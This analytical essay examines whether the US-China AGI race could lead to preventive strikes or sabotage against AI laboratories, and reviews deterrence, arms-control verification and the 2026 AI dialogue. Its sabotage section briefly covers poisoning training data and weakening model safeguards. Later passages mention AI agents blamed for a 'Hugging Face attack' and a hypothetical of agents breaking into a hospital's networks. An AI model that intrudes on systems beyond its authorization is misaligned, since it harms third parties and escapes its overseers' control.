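Mueller separates the desire to attack from the decision to do so. For the AI race to lead to an attack, it would first have to make leaders more interested in using force, and deterrence would then have to fail. He thinks most writing about AGI focuses on the desire. Plenty of leaders have feared and hated their rivals, yet wars between states are rare.

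Chinese leaders might not want to attack American laboratories. If they plan to follow closely and copy American discoveries, an attack would destroy the research they hope to use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

Some analysts, including Burdette and Demelash, consider a preventive attack fairly unlikely. The risk rises if leaders expect a large shift in power, think an attack would prevent it, and believe they could bear the consequences. Even a country that already had AGI might attack to stop others from catching up, and its new capabilities might make the consequences seem easier to bear.

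### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack: denial, punishment and reassurance.

Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A country can defend its data centers, hide them, harden them or spread its work across enough sites that losing one doesn't matter much. Frelinger and Mueller later made this resilience part of their own strategy. The size and variety of the American AI industry already help, but a country has to pay for most defenses in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Denial also works badly against cheap attacks such as computer viruses, which a government may try even if it expects to fail.

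Punishment means threatening to retaliate. The United States and China already have armed forces that can do this, so it may cost less than protecting every laboratory and power line. But destroying the attacker's data centers in return may not be enough. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out, a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own data centers to destroy its rival's more valuable ones. A threat of nuclear war would be frightening enough to deter large attacks, but few people would believe it in response to minor sabotage. A state that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear any retaliation.

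Reassurance makes leaving a rival alone more attractive. The United States and China could share some technology or make their AI programs more transparent. Without reassurance, strategic desperation can lead a state into a disastrous war, and Mueller gives Japan in 1941 as an example. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel the same desperation. However, promises to share the benefits of AGI are hard to trust because the winner could later break them. Mueller suggests benefits that continue only while both sides behave well.

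These approaches can undermine one another. A country can't both protect its data centers as well as possible and leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Transparency may make a rival less suspicious, but it may also help the rival plan an attack. This is a problem for Kreps, since a frightened government could use the disclosures she recommends to choose what to bomb.

Some measures have fewer drawbacks. Being able to identify who carried out a cyberattack makes retaliation more credible without threatening anyone who hasn't attacked. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war. He acknowledges that the US government may struggle to do this, because AI companies are more prominent in the debate and exaggeration helps them attract investment.

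### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could make the race safer. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers if those failed. Since every state would expect this, none would try. The three argue that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the major powers are already in this situation.

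The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence is imperfect. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it has to act before its rival succeeds, based on its own estimate of the rival's progress. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that it's unclear what would cross the threshold for action and that other states might not be able to see when someone had crossed it. For example, a very large training run could be an attempt at dominance or the development of a commercial chatbot.

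IAPS considers whether China would notice an American bid for dominance in time to stop it. If AI improved extremely fast, China might find out too late. If it improved slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage, leaving China nothing to prevent. Progress over months or years would probably give China time to react. A breakthrough in algorithms could still surprise it, though IAPS thinks that would be out of line with the fairly steady progress so far. IAPS also lists a reason sabotage may be unnecessary: even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

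Even a well-timed attack might not achieve much. Bombing a data center destroys chips, but the developers may have copies of the model elsewhere, and they will remember how they built it. Mueller notes that it would be hard to make American AI vulnerable enough for MAIM, because the industry is so large and competing private companies own much of it. If sabotage delayed a project by only a few months, the attacker would have to repeat it, risking escalation each time.

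Defenders of MAIM can reply that the Cold War's thresholds were also vague at first, and that governments can make MAIM's clearer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states discuss which actions would bring which responses, and build large data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These precautions seem sensible if attacks are likely, but governments may also be more tempted to bomb a data center if fewer people would die.

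There is also little public evidence that the system already works, since no government is known to have sabotaged an American AGI project. Other states may not believe the companies' claims about AGI, may expect to catch up, or may find sabotage harder than the theory assumes. They may also have tried it without being noticed, though that would not deter anyone.

### The CNAS report

*Superpowers and AGI* brought these options into public debate in August 2026. Jacob Stokes, who once worked on Joe Biden's national security staff, wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Much of it concerns what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first.

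Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) lists options in order of increasing risk: diplomacy and faster American development, then intelligence work and acquiring the rival's know-how, then cyber operations. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He puts missiles and bombs last because they are the most dangerous option, which is much weaker support for bombing than TechRadar's headline suggests.

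Other parts of the report weaken the case for an attack. As Il Quotidiano del Sud summarizes it, Stokes argues that the first country to reach AGI wouldn't automatically become supreme, because it would still have to turn the technology into economic growth, political influence and military power. He also doesn't think China has made AGI a formal national goal, although its latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it. He considers AI harder to monitor than a nuclear program, since chips, data centers, electricity and skilled engineers all have civilian uses. A president who wanted to bomb a Chinese AGI project would therefore have worse evidence than leaders have had about nuclear programs, and less certainty that success would be worth the risk.

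*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, responded by comparing talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and stressing that both countries have nuclear weapons. It also pointed to the think tank's close ties to official Washington and warned that the report's ideas might become policy. The newspaper has obvious reasons to sound outraged, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think. But it shows how readers abroad can mistake one analyst's list of options for a government's plans, the kind of misreading that worries Kreps.

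### Past attacks on weapons programs

Governments have faced a similar choice when they suspected a rival was building nuclear weapons. In the cases below, they sometimes attacked on poor evidence and sometimes held back despite good evidence.

| Target | Possible attacker | How certain was it? | Could the target retaliate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | United States | Sure that China was working on a bomb, but wrong about the date | Against American forces and allies in Asia, without nuclear weapons | No attack |
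| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Certain, since China had tested several bombs | With a huge army and a few nuclear weapons | No attack |
| Osirak reactor in Iraq, 1981 | Israel | The prime minister was sure, but intelligence chiefs had doubts | Barely, because Iraq was at war with Iran | Bombed |
| Iraq, 2003 | United States and allies | Highly confident, and wrong | Weakly, though the attackers expected chemical weapons | Invaded |
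| North Korea, 2003 | United States | Fairly sure that it was pursuing weapons | Against Seoul, and perhaps with one or two nuclear weapons | No attack |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and United States | Sure about its enriched uranium, less sure that it had decided to build a bomb | With missiles, but no nuclear weapons | Bombed |

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how the United States considered stopping China from getting nuclear weapons. President Kennedy worried that a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable, and in 1963 his envoy sounded out Khrushchev about preventing it, without success. In August 1964, after American satellites had photographed the Chinese test site, analysts concluded that the site would soon be ready but that China probably wouldn't test a bomb until after the end of the year. China tested one on October 16. The bomb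 used uranium, although the analysts had expected plutonium.

President Johnson's advisers had decided a month earlier that they would rather let the test happen than attack without provocation. A State Department study had argued that a few Chinese bombs wouldn't change the balance of power much, and that the United States couldn't be sure of finding every important nuclear site. That uncertainty was a reason for restraint. The United States also had an overwhelming nuclear arsenal, so it could tolerate being wrong about China. A government that expected AGI to make its own arsenal useless would find such a mistake much harder to tolerate.

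The nearest precedent for one nuclear power considering an attack on another came five years later. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Moscow may have been bluffing to bring China to negotiations. If it was serious, it still didn't attack, despite having good information about China's capability. A few Chinese weapons and the prospect of a long land war were apparently enough to deter it.

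Israel had less to fear in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. France had supplied the reactor, international inspectors were visiting it, and experts disagreed about how useful it would have been for making a bomb. Prime Minister Menachem Begin was convinced that Iraq meant to use one against Israel, but the heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services had reservations about the attack. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid made Saddam Hussein more determined to get nuclear weapons and led Iraq to start a larger, secret program. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

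In 2002, American intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had continued its weapons programs. The State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear program, and international inspectors who returned to Iraq that November found no sign that it had resumed. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003. Investigators later concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. Saddam had been reluctant to remove all doubt about his weapons, partly because he wanted to deter Iran.

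The invasion of Iraq is evidence against the idea that openness prevents war. Iraq had let inspectors in, but the US government had stopped trusting Iraqi denials, and the inspectors couldn't prove that nothing was hidden. Some American officials also wanted to overthrow Saddam for reasons that had little to do with nuclear weapons, so better intelligence might not have prevented the invasion.

North Korea is a useful comparison because it had a more advanced nuclear program than Iraq and faced the same American president. In early 2003 it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted a reactor that could produce plutonium. But its artillery could hit Seoul, and the CIA thought it might already have one or two bombs, and the United States chose to negotiate. China's interest in preventing a war next door may also have mattered, so the threat of retaliation wasn't the only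 difference between the two cases.

Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent in June 2025, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In March, the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran wasn't building a nuclear weapon. Israel said it had newer evidence and attacked on June 13. The United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and then struck an American base in Qatar after giving warning, but its allies were weak and its air defenses were already badly damaged. A ceasefire took effect on June 24.

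American officials disagreed about how long the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear program. An early intelligence assessment estimated a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. The attack had not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear program, and in February 2026 the United States began striking Iran again, possibly for other reasons as well.

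The attacks on Iraq's nuclear program in 1981 and Iran's in 2025 both left outsiders knowing less about those programs. The same could easily happen with AI. A country that lost its data centers to an air raid would probably hide the next ones better and publish less about its models, leaving the attacker even less certain of its progress.

In all of these cases, the attackers chose countries without nuclear weapons. That suggests retaliation mattered more than certainty, although six well-known cases can't prove it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied a larger set of cases in which states attacked or considered attacking nuclear programs between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to do so when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged sharply, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly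 autocratic. However, Kreps and Fuhrmann found little support for the idea that fear of military retaliation held states back.

This apparent contradiction arises because the study counts serious consideration of an attack as well as actual attacks. The United States in 1964 and the Soviet Union in 1969 may both have considered attacking because they felt threatened, then decided against it because of the likely consequences. The study's targets also didn't yet have nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence of how the United States and China would behave toward each other. It does suggest that hostility between them could lead one to seriously consider an attack, even if deterrence then prevented it.

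### Sabotage and cyberattack

A government that won't risk bombing a rival might still try a smaller attack. The computer worm Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 of the machines Iran was using to enrich uranium. Many experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which didn't publicly admit responsibility. The attack gained them some time without starting a war, but Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

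An AI laboratory offers more opportunities for subtle damage. A saboteur could corrupt training data, introduce small errors into code or interfere with a data center's cooling. Large training runs often go wrong, so the developers might mistake the damage for an ordinary failure. This makes the sabotage safer for the attacker, but Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may have limited effects.

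Secret sabotage meant to prevent one of Brundage's dangers could cause another. A developer might blame a foreign government for an accident caused by its own haste, and ask its government to respond. Or the saboteur might damage the safeguards on a powerful model without stopping the project, which would make a loss of control more likely.

A government may find stealing a rival's technology more attractive than destroying it. Theft can keep the government from falling too far behind, though it doesn't stop the rival, and getting caught stealing is less likely to start a war than an attack is.

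Data centers have already become targets in war. TechRadar reports that Iran hit Amazon Web Services data centers with missiles and knocked some American military capabilities offline. The strikes show that data centers are vulnerable, but because Iran was already fighting the United States, they are weak evidence of whether a government would start a war to destroy one.

### What an attacker would have to believe

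For one nuclear power to attack another's AGI program openly, its leaders would probably have to believe all of the following:

- The rival is close to AGI, and the intelligence about its progress is good enough to act on.
- AGI would let the rival dominate them despite their nuclear weapons, or the rival would lose control of it with disastrous results.
- The attack would stop the program or delay it long enough to matter.
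- The rival wouldn't respond with a nuclear attack, or the danger from AGI is bad enough to justify that risk.
- Nothing safer would work, such as stealing the technology, speeding up their own program or negotiating.

Leaders don't need to be certain of any of these if they are frightened enough. Suppose a leader thinks domination by a rival would be half as bad as nuclear war. The leader puts the chance of domination at 60 percent without an attack and 40 percent after one, because the rival might rebuild. The attack then looks worthwhile if the leader thinks it has less than a 10 percent chance of causing a nuclear war. If the leader finds Fearon convincing and puts the chance of domination at 6 percent without an attack and 4 percent after one, the acceptable risk of nuclear war falls to 1 percent. (All these numbers are invented.)

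Better information about the rival's progress would mostly help leaders judge whether they are losing the race, but it can't settle whether the winner would dominate them. Fearon's argument would help more with that second question if leaders accepted it, because they could then learn that they were losing without concluding that they had to attack.

Covert sabotage requires much less confidence than bombing, because a government only has to think that it might slow the rival down and probably won't get caught. Sabotage is therefore more likely, and the main risk of war may come from a small operation that the other side discovers during a crisis and mistakes for the start of a larger attack.

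## Would going faster or slower reduce the danger?

Governments could try to lower the risk of attacks and accidents by reaching AGI sooner or by racing more carefully. Kreps recommends speed, provided rivals can see each other's progress. Brundage wants every leading developer to meet common standards, which would probably slow the race even though he doesn't propose a speed limit. Both approaches require governments to reveal information they would rather keep secret.

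### Using AGI to forecast crises

In her volume with colleagues, Kreps gives two reasons to move quickly. A shorter wait leaves less time for miscalculation, and AGI could help prevent wars once it exists. She thinks of AGI as "cognitive infrastructure", a system that simulates crises and warns leaders about consequences they hadn't considered. A government could use it to estimate the economic damage from sanctions, the domestic effects of a blockade or the chance that a proxy conflict would escalate. The system would not choose targets or control weapons.

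She expects much of the benefit to come from forecasts that rivals share. In her view, most crises escalate because governments misread each other, so even partial agreement about the consequences of a move could give diplomats a common starting point. Governments and companies would build their own simulation platforms and agree on common stress tests, input assumptions and output formats, rather than rely on a single AGI under United Nations control, which she considers implausible. Taking part would be voluntary, and nobody would have to hand over a proprietary system.

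Fearon's bargaining example shows how a shared forecast could prevent war even if the forecast was wrong. A refused anything below 85 out of 100 and B would concede at most 80, because they disagreed about A's chance of winning. If both accepted a forecast that A had an 80 percent chance of winning, A would settle for 70 and B would concede up to 90, which leaves room for a deal.

This works if the two sides have judged the same facts differently. But if one side is confident because it has a secret weapon, it has no reason to accept a forecast that leaves the weapon out, and adding the weapon to the simulation would reveal it. A government also has reason to hide its real red lines, since they show its rival how far it can safely push, but entering false ones would spoil the forecast.

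### Would a fast race stay open?

Competition gives states reasons to hide their progress, since rivals can learn from disclosures what to copy and how much to hurry. Kreps acknowledges this prisoner's dilemma and responds that states can become more transparent in small, verifiable steps.

Small steps build trust because each side can check one before taking the next, so they work better in a slow race than a fast one. If inspectors report every six months, two rivals get about 30 checks in 15 years but only six in three years. A faster race would also make secrets more valuable near the end, when a few months might decide who came first.

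Kreps replies that slow development could be worse, because it might produce a patchwork of secret "almost-AGIs" that fail in unpredictable ways. This could happen, but slow development doesn't have to be secret, since companies that spend ten years on AGI will still want to sell products along the way.

### When would the uncertainty end?

Speeding up also helps less if AGI has no clear moment of arrival. Successive systems might meet some definitions of AGI but not others, and governments could argue for years about whether a rival had reached it. Kreps calls the lack of an agreed definition part of the problem and expects systems with some of AGI's properties to come before AGI itself.

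Even if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived, states would start to wonder who would reach superintelligence first. They would again be unsure how close their rivals were and how much power the winner would get. Suppose, as before, that the chance of war is 2 percent a year while this kind of uncertainty lasts. Thirty years of waiting for AGI would then bring a total risk of about 45 percent. The total would be the same if AGI came after 15 years and superintelligence made the next 15 just as uncertain.

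Going faster therefore reduces the danger only if the yearly risk falls after AGI arrives. Kreps doesn't discuss superintelligence, but she could say that governments would already have AGI's forecasts to guide them by the time it arrived. Her case for speed would then depend on how good those forecasts were.

### What AGI might be unable to predict

Fearon's example of the general who tosses a coin in private is a problem for this hope. No amount of intelligence can predict the toss, and an opponent who knows a machine is trying to predict them has a reason to act more randomly. Leaders may also not know what they will do until a crisis comes. A shared forecast can also change what it predicts. If both governments read that one of them will probably back down, that government may refuse to so as not to look weak, and the other may push harder.

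It would also be hard to tell whether the forecasts were accurate. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, but nuclear crises are rare. Suppose one AGI gives each crisis a 2 percent chance of ending in war and another gives it 5 percent. The chance of twenty crises passing without a war would be about 67 percent if the lower figure were right and about 36 percent if the higher one were. After twenty such crises, which could take decades, governments still wouldn't have strong evidence about which system to trust.

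Kreps recognizes that governments might treat the forecasts as neutral truth, and that a model's invented facts could pass through several steps of a decision and cause escalation. She proposes letting armed forces test the systems early and plan for known faults, much as they use maintenance records for aircraft. That should help with recurring faults, such as a model inventing a troop movement, but less with a mistaken judgment about one leader in one crisis, because that crisis won't happen again.

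The forecasts could still help with questions that have more evidence behind them, such as how sanctions would affect trade. But a correct forecast that one side will soon be much weaker might encourage that side to attack, as in the models of war where better information raises the risk.

### Brundage's standards

Brundage proposes three kinds of standard that he thinks the United States and China could both accept.

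Developers would have to keep humans in control of their AI. People can disagree about which tasks to delegate to it, but neither government gains if the other loses control of its AI systems entirely.

The most capable projects, perhaps five to ten of them, would also have to meet a minimum level of security. The United States and China both want to keep advanced models away from terrorists and smaller states. Brundage thinks each might even want the other's laboratories to be secure, just as it generally wants the other's nuclear weapons under firm control.

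Finally, developers would have to stop their models from helping people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. One possible rule is that getting dangerous help from a closed model must cost more than getting the same capability another way. If a group could hire the necessary expertise for $100,000 (an invented figure), testers would have to show that bypassing the model's safeguards would cost more. Otherwise the developer would have to give notice before releasing the model.

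The agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Brundage would start with computing power because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Large data centers also use a lot of electricity. He would model the system on the international agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical facilities.

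He admits that counting chips isn't enough. One country can use a data center in another, inspectors may not know what the chips are being used for, and better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centers by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Inspectors who counted only the legal chips inside China would have missed both.

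American export controls may make this kind of monitoring harder. They are supposed to preserve the American lead, but they also encourage China to make its own chips. Brundage warns that two separate supply chains would complicate tracking and give the countries less reason to negotiate.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating limits on the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its competitors did. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had agreed and made the same promise. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch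 Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model by itself.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government supported a slowdown. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), relayed an Axios report that the Trump administration had explicitly rejected calls for one. The article also said that China's foreign ministry had disputed the American companies' argument and warned against spreading panic. According to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, from the Hong Kong site now財經, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked, and that OpenAI's managers, not its agents, were responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

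Bessent is right that a company can stop, and several did in 2026, but one that stops alone for long loses ground to the others. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe this as a prisoner's dilemma in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), and think governments face it too. Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears falling further behind. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would benefit the leader most, so Chinese officials have reason to distrust one proposed by a leading American company.

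Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. A slowdown longer than that lead, estimated at two to eight months, would need China's agreement.

### Does slowing down prolong the danger?

Kreps could object that a slowdown extends the uncertain years before AGI. But an agreement with inspections also makes those years less uncertain, and the second effect could outweigh the first. These invented numbers show how:

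| Path to AGI | Years | Chance of war each year | Total chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 15 | 2% | 26% |
| Slowdown without verification | 20 | 2% | 33% |
| Slowdown in which each side suspects the other of cheating | 20 | 3% | 46% |
| Verified slowdown | 20 | 1% | 18% |

In this example, five more years are worth having if verification cuts the yearly risk of war from 2 percent to less than about 1.5 percent. The example covers only war, but extra time could also reduce accidents if developers spent it on safety.

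Kreps could accept a verified slowdown more easily than an unverified one. Unlike test scores, a government's willingness to admit inspectors and give up some speed reveals something about its intentions, because those terms would hinder a government bent on dominating its rivals.

However, a slowdown could create a new kind of crisis. Both countries might keep accumulating chips while limiting their use, so whichever broke the agreement could advance very quickly. If inspectors found a violation, the other government might have only weeks to respond. It might also mistake a technical dispute for a bid to win the race, so the agreement would need a procedure for settling such disputes before either government acted on them.

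### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Kreps and Brundage both rely on states letting rivals check something, and those checks may be dangerous. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that the inspected state becomes vulnerable, and that often no level of inspection does both. They found this conflict in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War.

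Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, so each percentage point in a state's chance of winning a war is worth 1 to it. An agreement would save a state 5 in military spending. Even if both sides wanted an agreement, the state would refuse one whose inspections reliably caught cheating but also revealed weaknesses that lowered its chance of winning by 8 points. It would accept if better methods could catch the same cheating while lowering its chance by only 3 points.

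The conflict may be worse for AI than for missiles. An inspector who sees a missile learns where it is, but the owner can still move it, while an inspector who sees the code for a new training method can bring that method back to their own country. Satellites could count missile launchers without anyone entering a base, but they can't show what a data center is training.

Brundage hopes that auditors can develop tests that reveal whether a developer is complying and very little else. For instance, an auditor might examine a model and report only that it had passed. Both sides would have to trust that auditor, and two governments that spy on each other may struggle to agree on one. Brundage also thinks the research needs to speed up a great deal before such audits could support an international agreement. Governments could begin with measures that expose less, such as joint safety research,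 visits between laboratories and advance notice of major releases.

### Keeping military AI recognizable

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe try to reduce the problem in their chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look so alike, and AI is spreading so widely through the economy, that inspections would expose commercial secrets as well as military ones. Nuclear technology is easier to control because it is confined to a small part of the economy and needs facilities that outsiders can observe.

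They therefore propose keeping military AI distinguishable from civilian AI instead of trying to control AI in general. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would set common standards for telling the two apart. Military systems might carry watermarks that others could verify, run on different hardware or follow particular safety protocols. An inspector could then check for the distinguishing feature without studying everything a system does.

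Companies might join because governments would pay more for systems that met the standards, help with the cost of compliance, and close valuable markets to companies that refused. The volume's editors think such a group could supply the incentives that Brundage's standards need.

The proposal would help most with one of Kreps's concerns, that a government might mistake a commercial project for a military one. It could also make a secret military program riskier to run, because hiding one would break an agreed rule. But the cartel's power depends on who joins. If China stayed out and built its own chips and models, threats to exclude Chinese companies from Western markets would have limited effect.

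It also seems less suited to AGI than to ordinary military software. An AGI that a company trained to do office work might also be able to plan a cyberattack, so a rival would still fear it even if its hardware were honestly labeled as civilian. Keeping civilian AGI off military systems would require continuing checks on how people used it, which would again mean intrusive inspections.

### Preparing for either speed

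RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy avoids the choice between fast and slow. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race would be dangerous if states expected the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The country would then have less to fear from coming second, and its leaders would have more options whatever happened.

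They draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War. A country whose AI industry and armed forces could survive a surprise might tolerate not knowing exactly how advanced its rival was, much as secure second-strike forces made it less dangerous to misjudge a rival's arsenal. That would help with Kreps's problem without requiring China to disclose anything. It would also help with Brundage's, because a government less afraid of losing has less reason to cut corners.

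The comparison has limits. A submarine gives its owner a fairly clear ability to retaliate, but nobody knows what protection against a rival's AGI would require. Countermeasures could also look threatening, since research on stopping a Chinese cyberattack might help the United States carry one out. And a country that could survive a rival's AGI might still be unable to control its own. Resilience might limit the damage from an escaped system, but it would make the developer more careful only if it also reduced the pressure to hurry.

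### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Much of this has not yet been put into practice, but Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held a first round of talks on AI in New York on September 20, 2026. At a summit in Washington five days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly the same except for the name of the talks. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "AI", while China calls them an AI dialogue. Trump's term could cause confusion because he uses it for all AI, while researchers use it for something that doesn't yet exist. Neither side agreed to slow down. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)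 reports that Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

The channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. But the governments still have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call, as The Straits Times notes in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. They also need to hear about incidents from their own companies first. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries would need rules requiring companies to report incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, called for a common definition of a major risk, deadlines for reporting, and consequences for governments that fail to report, in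 an article 华尔街见闻 reposted as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

A message through the channel also has to be believable. A government that had ordered a cyberattack would have good reason to call it an accident. To prove that an attack really was accidental, the sender might have to share the agents' logs, which could reveal how the system worked. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects such information.

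After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement would address Brundage's flash war if both armed forces followed it. However, VOA points out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained which operations are "major" or how anyone would check compliance.

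In the same week, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips and rented computing power. China's commerce ministry said this violated the leaders' understandings, but on November 24 it extended a pause on its mineral export controls. Both governments seem to want the talks to continue despite the competition.

The United States and China scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. No outcome seems to have become public by early December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

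British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a wider safety pact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report. The pact would start with a coalition of willing countries, though Burnham would still need American and Chinese approval. The summit is only weeks before Brundage's deadline.

### Measures that help under both diagnoses

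Governments can act without first settling the dispute between Kreps and Brundage. Some measures would reduce both misunderstanding and haste, though each has drawbacks.

| Measure | Effect on uncertainty | Effect on the race | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Helps a government tell an accident from an attack | Lets others contain an accident sooner | The receiver may not believe the message |
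| Agreed tests before release | Shows whether a rival is taking precautions | Makes it harder to skip testing | Misses models that developers keep secret |
| Human approval of major military action | Gives leaders time to check a doubtful warning | Limits the race to automate war | Outsiders can't easily verify it |
| Resilient data centers and armed forces | Makes misjudging a rival less costly | Makes coming second less frightening | Countermeasures may look like preparations for attack |
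| Better security at leading laboratories | Mixed, because it also blocks spying that may reassure a rival | Keeps stolen models away from careless users | Needs some disclosure to replace what spies would have learned |

Agreed tests may be the best next step after the channel itself. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could agree on the tests while keeping the models, the code and most of the results private. Each government could also enforce the rules on its own companies, so neither would have to admit the other's inspectors at first.

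A government could adopt such rules even if its rival refused. The incidents of 2026 gave American regulators reasons unrelated to China to require testing, and Chinese regulators don't want AI agents operating uncontrolled in their networks either. Zhang and Du similarly argue for cooperating to contain cyber incidents before they spread through shared software, which requires neither trust nor a slowdown. A rule that delayed a release by a few weeks would do little harm even with a lead of two months, but one that delayed it by half a year would probably need an agreement with Beijing.
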